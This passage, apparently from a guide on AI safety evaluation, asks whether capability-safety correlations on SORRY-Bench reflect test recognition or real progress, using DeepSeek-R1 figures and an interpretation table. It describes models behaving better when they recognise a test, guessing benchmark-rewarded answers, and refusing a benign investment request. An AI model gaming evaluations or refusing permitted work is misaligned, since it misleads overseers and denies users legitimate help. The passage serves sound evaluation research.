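A correlation with capability may also be genuine. A more capable model may be better at recognising dangerous requests, and developers may put more safety training into their best models. Assuming that every positive correlation is an artefact would mean overlooking real progress.

The SORRY-Bench figures give this explanation some support. When the prompt had no added cues, safety already correlated with size at 0.77, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a test most often, in 12% of its answers. Full information about the test raised its stated recognition by 76 percentage points and its safety score by 0.31, which implies a shift of about 0.31/0.76 = 0.41 per recognised test. At a rate of 12%, recognition would add about 0.05 to its score without cues. DeepSeek-R1 leads the weakest model by 0.38, so stated recognition explains little of the lead.

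The estimate depends on the monitor's count, which misses silent recognition, and that could be much more common. A better score on SORRY-Bench also doesn't always mean better conduct. Fan and colleagues point out that the benchmark scores refusal as the better response to some requests whose harm is debatable, such as designing a personal investment strategy for a graduate student. A model that refuses this request may be guessing what the benchmark rewards.

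The two explanations predict different results in simulated deployment, where models continue real conversations and have little reason to suspect a test. If more capable models really behave better, they should keep their lead there, but if the lead comes from recognizing tests, it should shrink or disappear. As with realistic audits, the comparison is fair only if the temptations to misbehave are similar.

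A lead that survives could still come from models guessing the wanted answer, so the builder should also check whether it holds on opaque items. If it does, the lead is hard to explain by test-taking skill.

The table lists interpretations of the patterns a builder is most likely to see. Each interpretation assumes the builder has confirmed that recognition was lower in the version with few cues.

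| Correlation with few cues | Correlation with many cues | Cue effect | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Clearly positive | Grows with capability | Recognition can create the correlation, unless the cue also gives away the wanted answer |
| Clearly positive | About the same | Similar in all models | Recognition doesn't explain the correlation; better conduct, guessing the wanted answer and instruction-following remain possible |
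| Clearly positive | Higher | Grows with capability | Recognition adds to a link that exists without it; compare the slopes |
| Near zero | Near zero | Large and similar in all models | Scores are misleading as levels, but recognition doesn't tie the ranking to capability |
| Clearly positive | Near zero | Shrinks with capability | Cues hide a difference between models, or the strongest models have reached the top of the scale |
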